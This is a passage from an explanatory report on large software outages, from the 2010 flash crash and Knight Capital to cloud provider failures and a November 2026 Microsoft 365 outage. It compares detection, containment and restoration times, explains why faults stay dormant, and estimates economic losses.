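Two years earlier, an automatic pause had helped to stop a much larger fall. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American stocks briefly lost about $1 trillion in value. A fund manager's program had been selling E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. It sold about 35,000 of them between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., as buyers were disappearing, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

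At 2:45:28 the CME, the exchange where E-Minis trade, automatically paused trading in them for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through (IFM, 2011). Buying interest picked up, and when trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and then began to recover.

The pause didn't switch off the selling program, which ran until 2:51 and was by then selling into a rising market. It also didn't prevent a second liquidity crisis, which began at about 2:45 by FOW's account. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

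A five-second pause, which gave buyers enough time to return in 2010, would probably have done little to stop Knight's losses. Power Peg would have carried on after any pause because its orders didn't depend on what other traders did. A pause triggered by sharp price moves might also have missed much of the trading, since Bogousslavsky and colleagues found that the stocks Knight bought most heavily rose by only about 4 per cent. The clearest sign of trouble was the number of trades coming from 212 small orders, and only Knight could compare those trades with the orders behind them.

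## How quickly are global cloud outages detected and repaired?

When Knight's software failed, its customers could send their orders to rival firms. A fault at a large cloud provider is harder to work around, because thousands of companies rent from the same provider and competitors often go down together. Providers usually publish a report after a very large outage, often with a timeline, so readers can compare how long each stage took.

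### How the outages began

Most of the outages compared here began with routine work:

- In February 2017 an employee of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, mistyped a command while looking into a slow billing system. The command removed too many of the servers behind S3, a file-storage service, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*.
- In June 2019 a bug in Google's maintenance software shut down the network control plane in several places at once, when the maintenance concerned only one of them (Google Cloud (2019) also blamed two wrong settings that were normally harmless).
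- In July 2019 Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic to its customers' websites, sent out a firewall rule that used up its servers' processing power, as Graham-Cumming explained in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (2019).
- In November 2020 AWS added servers to Kinesis, a service that processes streams of data. Each server in the group kept a small task running for every other server, so the additions pushed all of them over a limit on the number of tasks, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020).
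- In July 2021 Akamai sent out settings with a formatting error, according to company notices that a network engineer passed on in *Global Akamai Outage* (Nussbacher, 2021).
- In October 2021 a maintenance command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres, as Facebook (2021) reported the next day.
- In December 2021 an automatic expansion of one AWS service set off a surge of connections, which overloaded the equipment linking two of the company's networks, according to AWS (2021).
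- In June 2025 a policy update with blank fields crashed Google Cloud services around the world, according to the passage from Google's report quoted by Willison (2025).

Some of these changes spread before anyone could have reacted. In 2019 Cloudflare's system for distributing settings delivered 99 per cent of changes to all the company's machines worldwide within 2.3 seconds. Cloudflare released its ordinary software in stages, starting with a site that only its own employees used. Firewall rules skipped those stages so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks. CrowdStrike sent out channel files separately for the same reason.

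### Eleven timelines

The harm often reaches everyone within seconds, so the table below treats it as having "stopped spreading" once the provider has removed or switched off the immediate cause. This marks the end of containment. Where that time isn't available, the table uses the nearest one that is. Restoration ends when the provider considered the main service normal. Few detection times are available, so the column after detection measures the whole time from first harm to the end of containment, including detection. A dash marks an interval with no figure.

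| Outage | Cause | Detection | First harm to containment | Restoration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS S3, February 2017 | Mistyped command | – | – | – | 4 h 17 min |
| Google Cloud, June 2019 | Bug in maintenance software | 2 min | 1 h 16 min | 3 h 9 min | 4 h 25 min |
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | Badly written firewall rule | 3 min | 25 min | 45 min | 1 h 10 min |
| AWS Kinesis, November 2020 | Too many servers for a built-in limit | – | 4 h 24 min | 12 h 44 min | 17 h 8 min |
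| Fastly, June 2021 | Customer setting that triggered a bug | 1 min | 49 min | 1 h 59 min | 2 h 48 min |
| Akamai, July 2021 | Formatting error in settings | – | 59 min | almost none | 59 min |
| Facebook, October 2021 | Maintenance command | – | – | – | about 5 h 40 min |
| AWS, December 2021 | Surge of connections | – | 6 h 4 min | 48 min | 6 h 52 min |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Blank fields in a policy update | – | – | – | 7 h 27 min |
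| AWS DynamoDB, October 2025 | Empty address record | – | 2 h 37 min | 11 h 55 min | 14 h 32 min |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Oversized settings file | – | 3 h 10 min | 2 h 36 min | 5 h 46 min |
| **Median** | | 2 min | 1 h 57 min | 2 h 18 min | 5 h 40 min |

Facebook's account of its outage has no clock times, so the table uses Cloudflare's observations from its own network. According to Martinho and Strickx's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, the trouble began at about 15:40 UTC and Facebook's address worked again at 21:20. The total for Google Cloud in June 2025 comes from *Google Cloud incident* (2025) by Pingoru, a service that tracks status pages. The Kinesis times start from the first alarms, so some harm may have come earlier.

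Restoration time varies most. Akamai's service returned almost as soon as engineers undid the change, whereas Kinesis took nearly 13 hours to restore. The time from first harm to containment ranges from 25 minutes to just over six hours, and the three detection times differ by only two minutes.

Eight outages are too few to estimate the median restoration time precisely. If they were a random sample, there would be about a 93 per cent chance that the true median lay between the second-shortest and second-longest times, 45 minutes and 11 h 55 min. It would fall outside that range only if at most one of the eight outages was shorter than the median or at most one was longer, which is as likely as getting at most one head or at most one tail in eight coin tosses (18 chances in 256).

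CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes, which is ordinary compared with the outages in this table, but restoration took nearly 11 days, about 20 times the longest restoration time here. The difference is probably due to who owned the broken machines. Cloud providers repair their own equipment, often with a few commands, while CrowdStrike's customers had to repair millions of computers in thousands of places.

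The detection times are weak evidence that providers usually notice outages quickly, because all three come from outages that were hard to miss. Fastly's network was mostly returning errors, and Cloudflare had lost about 80 per cent of its traffic. None of AWS's reports on its four outages shows how long staff took to notice the problem. The Kinesis report gives the time of the first alarms but not when the harm began, and the other three give no clock time for when an alarm went off or when staff first noticed. In December 2021 the overload cut off the monitoring data that AWS's staff relied on, so they had to work from logs. At Akamai, the safety check on new settings raised alerts, but they neither stopped the change nor reached the engineers who understood the component. Providers that publish no detection time may well have been slower to notice than those that do.

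### A quick repair at Fastly

Fastly runs a content delivery network, which keeps copies of its customers' websites on servers around the world so visitors can load them from a nearby machine. On 12 May 2021 Fastly began installing new software with a bug that only an unusual combination of customer settings could trigger. No customer triggered it until 8 June, when one made a valid change to its settings and 85 per cent of Fastly's network began returning errors.

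Rockwell, in *Summary of June 8 outage*, gives this timeline:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 09:47 | Errors begin worldwide |
| 09:48 | Fastly's monitoring detects the disruption |
| 09:58 | Fastly posts a notice to customers |
| 10:27 | Engineers identify the customer's settings as the trigger |
| 10:36 | Services start to recover |
| 11:00 | Most services have recovered |
| 12:35 | Fastly considers the incident mitigated |
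| 17:25 | Fastly starts installing a permanent fix |

Finding the trigger took 39 of the first 49 minutes. Engineers then disabled the customer's settings, and services started to recover within nine minutes. The engineers didn't have to fully understand the bug or repair individual machines.

Fastly had contained the outage by removing one trigger, but the bug remained. The company began installing the fix almost seven hours after services had started to recover, and until then another customer with the same combination of settings could presumably have set the bug off again.

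Cloudflare's outage in July 2019 was even shorter, partly because Cloudflare had built a switch that could turn off one component everywhere. Its written plan for undoing a firewall change required building the whole firewall twice, which would have taken too long. At 14:02 UTC, engineers proposed using the switch. They couldn't log in to the control panel normally because the login service ran on the failed network, so they had to use a bypass that few of them had practised. They turned the firewall off at 14:07, and traffic was normal again two minutes later. Cloudflare tested its repair in a single city before turning the firewall back on at 14:52.

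### AWS in October 2025

AWS took 2 hours 37 minutes to fix the fault behind its outage of 19 and 20 October 2025, but its services in Northern Virginia took nearly 12 more hours to return to normal.

The fault involved DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of AWS's own services use. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, which turns names into numerical addresses. Because very many machines handle DynamoDB's traffic, AWS updates these addresses automatically. A program called the Planner writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that updates can continue if one copy fails.

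AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what went wrong:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans. A second Enactor applied the newest of them and began deleting plans that were much older.
3. The first Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, wrote its old plan over the new one for DynamoDB's main address.
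4. The second Enactor deleted the old plan, which removed every numerical address from DynamoDB's entry.

Engineers call this a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when separate processes act in an unlucky order. It left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. The three copies were a precaution against one failing, but this fault came from two working copies interfering with each other.

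From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, programs could not make new connections to DynamoDB in the region. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m., restored some internal tools by 1:15 and restored all the addresses by 2:25. Customers could connect again by 2:40, once the old DNS records stored on their computers had expired.

By then the outage had damaged EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical machine and must contact the machine every few minutes to keep the lease. This check depends on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. Existing virtual servers kept running, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a machine without a lease.

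When DynamoDB returned, the management software tried to renew the leases on a huge number of machines. It worked so slowly that attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added another to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several remedies, engineers began limiting new work and restarting the management software, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

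New virtual servers could now start, but many had no working network connection because the system that sends out network settings had its own backlog. This disrupted AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers and regularly test their equipment, dropping anything that fails. Machines still waiting for settings failed some tests and passed others, so the load balancers repeatedly dropped healthy equipment and took it back. The extra work slowed the testing system, which triggered the automatic removal of larger blocks of capacity. Some applications then had too little capacity left for their traffic. This is a *cascading failure*, in which the load of failed machines moves to healthy ones and overloads them.

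The load balancers' errors, a secondary failure, began at 5:30 a.m. AWS's monitoring detected them 82 minutes later, at 6:52, while its engineers were already fully occupied with the outage. The errors stopped after engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36. AWS gives 2:20 p.m. as the end of the event, but some customers of Redshift, a database service for analysing large datasets, waited much longer for their databases to be repaired. Redshift had automatically tried to replace servers whose credentials had expired while EC2 couldn't start replacements. AWS finished the repairs at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the outage began.

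The table's division between containment and restoration therefore favors AWS. The original fault was gone by 2:25 a.m., but new problems were still appearing three hours later. If containment ended when engineers stopped the load-balancer failures, it took nearly ten hours, and restoration took less than five.

Other large services have also been slow to restart. Kinesis ran on many thousands of front-end servers, and AWS could bring back only a few hundred an hour. Before working properly, each server had to rebuild its map of where data was stored, which competed with customers' requests for resources. If AWS had gone faster, the overloaded servers would have appeared unhealthy, and its systems would have removed them again. When S3 failed in 2017, AWS had not fully restarted the affected parts in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously in that time, and the restart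 and its safety checks took longer than expected.

Google's delay in June 2019 came instead from having to rebuild and redistribute the configuration data for its network control plane. Shutting down every copy of the control plane in several places had destroyed that data. Engineers found the cause at 13:01 Pacific time, but the new configuration didn't begin to go out until 14:03, and network capacity only started returning at 15:19. Google planned to store the data permanently and expected that to make recovery about ten times faster.

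In several of these outages, many customers lost less than the totals imply. DynamoDB customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. In December 2021 and October 2025, virtual servers that were already running kept working, but customers had trouble starting new ones. A business could continue if it had enough servers running and didn't depend on the affected services.

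### A wrong diagnosis at Cloudflare

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's staff at first misunderstood what was happening. Cloudflare sells a service that uses a machine-learning model to distinguish a website's human visitors from bots (automated programs). The model judges each visitor by a list of characteristics, called features, which it reads from a file that Cloudflare distributes across its network. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to a database's permissions caused the database to put multiple entries in this file, doubling its size.

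The larger file exceeded a built-in limit of 200 features, and a program that handles customers' traffic crashed, according to *Cloudflare Incident* (2025). From 11:20 UTC, visitors to many websites saw error pages. The outage affected services including the social network X, according to CyberInsider's *Cloudflare Blames Bot Management System for Yesterday's Widespread Outage* (2025).

*Massive Cloudflare outage was triggered by file that suddenly doubled in size* quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who later wrote that staff had "initially wrongly suspected" a very large denial-of-service attack, which floods a network with traffic until it fails. After identifying the file, staff stopped it from spreading and replaced it with an earlier version. Most services had recovered by 14:30 and all by 17:06.

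The suspicion was reasonable for a company that spends much of its time fending off such attacks. The crash also occurred in a different part of the system from its cause, a change to database permissions. Engineers who looked only for recent changes to the program that crashed might have found nothing suspicious.

Cloudflare had suspected an attack in July 2019 too. Staff ruled it out at 14:00 UTC, 15 minutes after the first alert, when data from a live machine showed that the firewall was using up processor capacity.

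Engineers met misleading signs in other outages too:

- **Akamai, July 2021.** The first alert to reach specialists pointed to a different DNS system, which delayed the search for the faulty settings. The outage had also cut off staff from some internal tools.
- **AWS, December 2021.** Staff noticed DNS errors and spent the first two hours moving DNS traffic away from the overloaded equipment. This helped several services, but the overload continued for hours.
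- **Facebook, October 2021.** Cloudflare's engineers briefly thought their own DNS service was broken, because it could no longer find Facebook.

A wrong diagnosis delays recovery most when the repair itself is slow. By 7:51 a.m. on the day of the Kinesis outage, engineers had a short list of possible causes, all of which would require restarting the whole front-end group. They most suspected a shortage of memory. If they had acted on that and been wrong, they would have had to restart everything a second time, doubling the recovery time. They kept investigating and at 9:39 confirmed that the cause was the limit on tasks. The extra 108 minutes of diagnosis probably saved several hours.

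Damaged tools can slow diagnosis as much as misleading clues can. In Google's June 2019 outage, engineers received an alert within two minutes but needed another 74 minutes to find the cause and stop the maintenance software. Their diagnostic tools had to share the congested network with other traffic, and some engineers had to travel to secure sites built to withstand disasters.

### Why average repair times mislead

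Companies often summarise their outage record as a *mean time to repair*, the average time they take to restore service. Many reliability researchers distrust this figure, and the outages above show why.

The mean restoration time in the table is 4 h 15 min, nearly twice the median, because two AWS outages, Kinesis and DynamoDB, account for almost three-quarters of the total restoration time. Without them, the mean falls to 1 h 33 min.

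This makes averages a poor guide to whether a company is improving. Suppose a company has ten outages in a year, nine lasting 30 minutes and one lasting 15 hours. The average is 117 minutes. If all ten outages last 30 minutes the next year, the average falls by about three-quarters, perhaps only because the company was lucky. If its engineers instead halve the length of the nine short outages, a real improvement, but there is another 15-hour outage, the average falls by only 12 per cent.

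When an outage starts and ends is also a matter of judgement. Google's 2019 report gives 11:45 as the start, but its detailed section lists data loss on some connections from 11:38. Counting from 11:38 would raise the detection time from two minutes to nine. The report also gives both 15:40 as the end and 16:10 as the return of full service. Some private network connections came back at 16:30, and one service had trouble distributing new settings until Tuesday, nearly two days after the outage began.

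Cloudflare counted 27 minutes for July 2019, stopping when traffic returned to normal. The table's 70 minutes include the next 43, when customers had no firewall of that kind. For December 2021, the table stops counting at 2:22 p.m., when AWS's network equipment had recovered, but one AWS service was still delivering messages with delays at 6:40 p.m. Counting until then would raise the restoration time from 48 minutes to just over five hours.

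Outside observers often give different figures from the providers. ThousandEyes' *AWS S3 Outage Likely Caused by Internal Network Issue* reports that the S3 outage lasted 2 h 56 min, while AWS puts it at 4 h 17 min. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, stopped counting at 12:36 p.m., soon after customers could start reading their files again, but storing new files didn't work normally until 1:54. For Fastly, Medina's *Inside the Fastly Outage* puts the end at about 10:50 UTC, nearly two hours before Fastly considered the incident mitigated. Fastly's own account is also a little unclear, because Fastly says 95 per cent of the network was working normally within 49 minutes, but its timeline shows services only beginning to recover at that point.

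Outside observers sometimes find a longer outage or an earlier start. ThousandEyes reported that Facebook was unavailable for more than seven hours, longer than the 5 h 40 min during which Cloudflare could not reach its address. Akamai gave 15:45 UTC as the start of its outage, but ThousandEyes saw failures from about 15:38, according to BTW Media.

The length of an outage also differs between customers. The software company GitLab recorded 2 h 56 min of disruption from the Google Cloud outage of June 2025 (*Incident Review*, 2025), while Pingoru lists 7 h 27 min for the whole event. Both figures can be right because Google restored some services and locations before others.

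Finally, providers publish detailed accounts of only a small number of outages. AWS lists seven, covering events between August 2019 and October 2025, or about one a year. Small faults are far more common. Graham-Cumming wrote that Cloudflare's engineers dealt with alerts about local problems many times a day, and that the company had gone six years without a global outage before July 2019. In the 60 days before that outage, its firewall team had handled 476 requests to change the rules, about one every three hours. The published reports therefore show how long major outages take to repair, but not how often a faulty change causes one, because nobody outside a provider can count the faults that its engineers caught in time.

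## How can a fault pass every test and stay hidden for months?

A staged rollout works well against a fault that appears immediately. If an update crashes every machine that installs it, the first small group goes down within minutes, engineers cancel the rest of the rollout, and most customers never notice.

Other faults do nothing until some condition arises. The fault in the payroll example needed a month-end, and Fastly's bug needed one customer's unusual settings. A rollout exposes such a fault only if the condition comes up while the rollout is under way. Suppose it arises at random, on average once every 120 days. The chance that it arises at least once in *t* days is

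1 − e^(−*t*/120)

A three-week rollout would then have about a 16 per cent chance of exposing the fault. For a 95 per cent chance, engineers would have to wait about 360 days, which is impractical for most changes and dangerous for security fixes. Even ordinary caution delays fixes. One urgent fix at Microsoft took five to six days to reach all the company's servers, according to an internal memo described in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*.

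A small first group also can't reproduce a breakdown that happens only when every machine has the change. If a server in that group fails under heavy load, its traffic moves to servers that still run the old version, which can handle it. Once the rollout is complete, no servers run the old version, so none are left to take the traffic.

### Code in stages, data all at once

The code behind Google's outage of 12 June 2025 was part of Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to a Google service is allowed and within the customer's quota. According to Google's report on the outage, engineers added a new kind of quota check on 29 May and installed it region by region. The new code ran only if a policy called for that check, and no policy did during the rollout, so Google installed the code in every region without running it in any of them.

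Two weeks later, Google added a policy with blank fields to the database that Service Control reads, and the database copied it around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control tried to use a missing value, which its code had no instructions for handling, so it crashed, then crashed again when it restarted. The code also had no *feature flag*, a switch that turns new code on or off without a new installation. With a flag, Google could have turned the check on in one place first, and its report concluded that this would have caught the fault.

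CrowdStrike had the same gap with its channel files. In both cases, engineers treated the data as less risky than the code, even though the data determined which code ran.

### A fault in the rollout system

The software that manages staged rollouts can also have hidden faults. In September 2020 Microsoft meant to send an internal test group an update for Azure AD, which handles sign-ins for Microsoft 365 and many other programs. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis* (2020) explains that a defect in the rollout system sent the update straight to the live service instead. The update crashed on startup.

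Only 17 per cent of sign-in attempts in the Americas succeeded during the outage. In Asia, the rate was 72 per cent for the first two hours and fell as low as 32 per cent once the working day began. The defect had also corrupted the records that an automatic rollback needed, so engineers had to undo the update by hand. Most customers could sign in again after about three hours.

### Worse on better machines

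In the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026, the rollout system worked but did not stop the fault. People reach Microsoft 365 through *gateways*, servers that receive each connection and pass it to the right service. In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a fix for the gateways that serve Exchange Online, its email service. In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) blamed a "latent Windows defect" that was not in the standard version of Windows.

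The fix spread worldwide over several weeks with no sign of trouble, according to a summary by Microsoft executive vice-president Charles Lamanna, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). It then ran everywhere for more than three months without harm.

The defect was *lock contention* in a process that handled incoming connections. When several tasks in a program need the same resource, a lock lets them use it one at a time, and if too many arrive, a queue forms.

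A lock like this causes more trouble on a computer with more processor cores. In an invented example, each request takes a thousandth of a second of one core's time and holds the lock for a twentieth of that, so the lock lets through at most 20,000 requests a second. A server with 8 cores can handle only 8,000 a second, so it runs out of processing power before it reaches the lock's limit. A server with 32 cores could handle 32,000, but the lock limits it to 20,000, and further requests pile up.

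Lamanna acknowledged that Microsoft ran its load tests mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores. This is normally the cautious choice, because a program that copes on a weak machine should cope on a better one. El Cronista (2026) reported that the test traffic also differed from what the gateways later received. On the newer servers, the queue used up processor time and memory until the servers stopped responding.

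### Three conditions on 12 November

Microsoft traced the failure to three conditions that occurred together:

- **Missing servers.** Nearly 14 per cent of gateway capacity was out of service. Lamanna's summary of 16 November attributed this to an unrelated issue the day before. The final report attributes it to planned maintenance, which IBTimes UK describes as the installation of a new version.
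- **Extra traffic from Teams.** Microsoft runs two separate sets of gateways so that services can move from one to the other when something breaks. At 01:07 UTC, a routing fault in the eastern United States caused Teams, the chat and meeting service, to move automatically to the gateways that Exchange Online used. The fault was regional, but the system moved Teams traffic for the whole world, according to Clubic's *Après la panne d'Outlook*.
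- **The daily peak in North America.** The outage began at 16:20 UTC, which was 11:20 in the morning in New York and 8:20 in California.

Microsoft maintains that the gateways could have handled all three conditions together if the defect hadn't been there. The extra Teams traffic had caused no trouble for about 15 hours. None of the conditions was unusual, and a load test on the newer servers with a realistic mix of traffic might have exposed the defect in July.

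Each server that failed then made the others more likely to fail. When a gateway server stopped responding, the traffic system sent its connections to others, as designed. Teknofilo's *Por qué cayó Microsoft 365* points out that these reserve servers had the same defect. With 14 of every 100 servers down, each of the rest carries 16 per cent more traffic than usual. With 34 down it carries 52 per cent more, and with 80 down, five times the usual traffic. In less than two hours the failure had spread through most of the North American servers.

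At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's and IBTimes UK's accounts of the final report. Lamanna's summary gave the figure without naming a region, and some news reports applied it to all the gateways. The worldwide share was probably lower, but when North America ran out of capacity, the traffic system sent connections to other regions and overloaded those too.

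Microsoft had divided its gateways into thousands of units, and into regions, partly so that a failure in one wouldn't reach the others. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* quotes Lamanna as saying that this isolation failed "due to a separate issue", which he didn't describe. Without that second fault, the first might have caused only an afternoon's outage in North America.

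Smaller failures had not given enough warning. Lamanna said the component had gone through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures", according to an internal memo reported by IBTimes UK. The remark is second-hand, but it fits Christiano's worry about people who are good at fixing small failures.

### Nearly 24 hours

The times below are in UTC.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | Microsoft starts installing the faulty fix |
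| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the Exchange Online gateways |
| 16:20 | Customers start losing access |
| About 16:40 | Microsoft sends its first notice to customers |
| 19:20 | Engineers realise that the problem is missing servers and not a surge in traffic |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers reverse the faulty fix on some of the servers |
| 11:35 | Service in Europe is back to normal |
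| 14:17 | Outlook on the web is back to normal worldwide |
| 16:10 | The impact on customers ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) puts the first notice about 20 minutes after widespread trouble began. Detection therefore took at most 20 minutes, if Microsoft counted from 16:20.

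Engineers took much longer to understand the fault. For three hours they thought it was a surge in traffic. On a server that is still working, a surge looks much like a shortage of other servers, since both bring more connections than it can handle. Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice-president, described the response as a "fog of war" in a memo that Reuters obtained and IBTimes UK summarised. Staff exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, and the diagnostic data was spread over several systems, so nobody could easily track which explanations colleagues had ruled out. Fortunately, Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage, according to Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*.

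If containment ended at 07:20, when engineers first removed the cause from some servers, it took 15 hours from the first harm. The slowest of the cloud outages compared earlier took just over six. Restoration took another 8 hours 50 minutes, for a total of 23 hours 50 minutes, which is also longer than for any of those outages. However, access varied by region and by how people connected, as 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) notes, and many users weren't cut off the whole time.

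### Why restarting and rolling back failed

Microsoft built its automatic recovery to handle a few failed servers at a time. On 12 November, a restarted server immediately received the waiting traffic and stopped responding again. Suppose 80 of 100 servers are down and engineers restart ten. The 30 working servers must handle the demand meant for 100, more than three times their normal share, and they still have the defect.

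Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could switch to the other gateways and recovered earlier, but Exchange Online couldn't. Moving Teams away removed one of the original conditions, but the overload continued because the failed servers were by then causing it themselves. Engineers call this a *metastable failure*, one that sustains itself after its trigger is removed.

Lamanna wrote that the usual rollback and feature flags could not quickly reverse the defect because it was several months old. He didn't go into detail, but presumably the earlier versions that engineers had ready in November all contained the July fix, and a version from before July would have lacked months of other changes.

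Engineers instead had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour of the faulty component. Each server then needed five steps:

1. Take it out of service.
2. Restart it, because it had stopped responding.
3. Install the update.
4. Restart it again so that the update took effect.
5. Return it to service.

Engineers did this with large blocks of servers, sometimes more than half a region at once. A staged rollout would normally start with a small group, but waiting traffic would probably have overloaded a small group as soon as it came back. They let connections return gradually.

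Microsoft normally tries to deliver a message for 24 hours before giving up, but it extended this to 48 hours for the delayed email. In the opening summary of its final report, Microsoft states that no email was lost, but Clubic noticed an exception on a later page. Some messages to personal Outlook.com mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired, and the senders received failure notices. Microsoft found no lost business messages.

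The outage also weakened some of Microsoft's defences against attack. Its system for removing malicious emails after delivery ran late because it lacked current information on threats. Some users who clicked on a link saw an option to skip the safety check. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack as the cause, but an attacker ready to exploit the outage would have had a better chance of succeeding than usual.

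### The air traffic network

On 13 November, hours after Microsoft's outage ended, a network failure hit 17 of the 22 American air traffic control centres and halted flights from about 3:30 to 8:15 p.m. The failure involved a network device, though 68 similar devices were running without trouble.

The reason this device was different is still unsettled, so the failure may not belong with the others discussed here. If the device was misconfigured or physically defective, there was no long dormant period and the other 68 may be sound. If all 69 share a defect that an unusual condition triggered in this one, the other 68 may fail when they meet such a condition, as Microsoft's gateways did. It is also unclear why trouble with one device could spread to so many centres.

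The clean record of the other 68 is weaker evidence than it may appear. If each new device independently had a 1 per cent chance of bringing down the network, the chance of installing 68 without an accident would be about even (0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 0.5). Even with a 4 per cent risk per device, the chance of a clean record would be about 6 per cent. If the trouble depends on a condition that none of the 68 has met, their record is almost no evidence about it.

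### Dormant periods compared

| Fault | Introduced | First harm | Dormant period | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 2005 | 1 August 2012 | about 7 years | An order carrying a reused flag |
| CrowdStrike | 28 February 2024 | 19 July 2024 | 142 days | A real pattern in the 21st field |
| Microsoft 365 | July 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 104 to 134 days | Heavy traffic on too few servers |
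| Fastly | 12 May 2021 | 8 June 2021 | 27 days | One customer's valid settings |
| Google Cloud | 29 May 2025 | 12 June 2025 | 14 days | A policy with blank fields |
| US air traffic network | unknown | 13 November 2026 | unknown | unknown |

Microsoft's dormant period is given as a range because the fix could have gone out on any day in July. Knight's is measured from the 2005 change to Power Peg, and would be less than a week if measured from when the server was missed.

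The table includes only faults that were eventually triggered. Widely used software presumably contains others that have not been triggered yet, and engineers will have removed some by accident while rewriting the code around them. The typical dormant period of all such faults could therefore be much longer than the table's figures, and nobody can calculate it from published outages.

A fault that stays dormant for a long time doesn't necessarily take long to repair. Fastly and CrowdStrike could stop new failures by withdrawing the trigger. At Microsoft, customers' normal workday use triggered the fault. Microsoft couldn't withdraw that, so its engineers had to find and remove the defect while the servers kept failing.

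## How much activity has a single software fault actually stopped?

Microsoft's engineers took almost a day to restore email, but they had electricity, telephones and most of the internet throughout. The breadth of an outage matters as well as its length, because recovery is easier when nearly everything else is still running. People can work around whatever has stopped and get help from those whose systems still work.

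### One computer in a hundred, one large company in four

The CrowdStrike update crashed less than 1 per cent of Windows computers but disrupted a much larger share of big organisations. Parametrix, which insures businesses against outages, reported in *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) that the update hit 124 of the 499 largest American companies other than Microsoft. Those included every airline on the list and, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024), about three-quarters of the top healthcare organisations and banks. Tully and colleagues found signs of disruption at 34 per cent of American hospitals.

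The gap arises partly because CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organisations. According to Parametrix, more than half of the Fortune 500 were CrowdStrike customers. The share of companies disrupted also overstates how much work stopped, because a company counts as disrupted if enough of its important machines fail, even if most of its staff can still work. The share of machines that crashed understates it, because one crashed server can idle a whole office.

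The fault disrupted technology companies relatively little, mostly because their cloud servers tend to run the Linux operating system, which the faulty file didn't affect. Of the roughly 6,000 technology companies that Parametrix monitors, 700 reported an interruption on 19 July, compared with about 300 on an ordinary working day. Some earlier outages produced more than 1,000 reports. If the file had crashed Linux servers too, many more businesses would have lost services they rent from these companies.

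### What the outages cost

Parametrix estimated that the crash cost the Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion in lost revenue and extra expenses, about what they take in every two and a half hours. Healthcare lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by finance at $1.15 billion and airlines at $0.86 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. The average loss per disrupted company ranged from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for airlines, according to Claims Journal's *Fortune 500's Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024).

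These figures come from a model Parametrix ran within a week of the crash, not from companies' accounts. Delta's own estimate of its loss, $500 million or more, provides a rough check. It is over half of what Parametrix estimated for all the Fortune 500 airlines together. Either the model's estimate for airlines was too low, or Delta's slow recovery made it a very unusual case, or both.

The $5.4 billion also leaves out smaller companies, most foreign ones and customers' knock-on losses. Parametrix told Reuters the worldwide cost could be $15 billion, according to Semafor.

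The usual estimate of losses from the Microsoft 365 outage is about $7 billion worldwide, from the consulting firm Anderson Economic Group. Antena 3's *Las 18 horas de desconexión de Microsoft* describes how the firm's head, Patrick Anderson, reached it. He started with 430 million users and assumed that most were only inconvenienced. He estimated that up to 26 million on the Thursday and up to 51 million on the Friday lost enough work to cause economic losses. If the $7 billion is based on those upper figures, it comes to about $90 per person per day, which is plausible for a few hours of office work. But the total depends almost entirely on a guess about how many people couldn't work, and Anderson called it a starting point.

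His firm later estimated that the ground stop in American air traffic on 13 November cost $1.9 billion and that the two events together cost the United States $6.1 billion, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). That leaves about $4.2 billion for Microsoft 365 in the United States.

The table compares these losses with annual output, assuming world output of roughly $110 trillion in 2024 and $120 trillion in 2026, and American output of roughly $29 trillion in 2024 and $32 trillion in 2026. The last column shows how long the economy would take to produce the amount lost if output were spread evenly over every hour of the year.

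| Loss | Estimate | Compared with | Share of a year's output | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, Fortune 500 | $5.4 billion | United States | 0.019% | 1 h 38 min |
| CrowdStrike, worldwide | $15 billion | World | 0.014% | 1 h 12 min |
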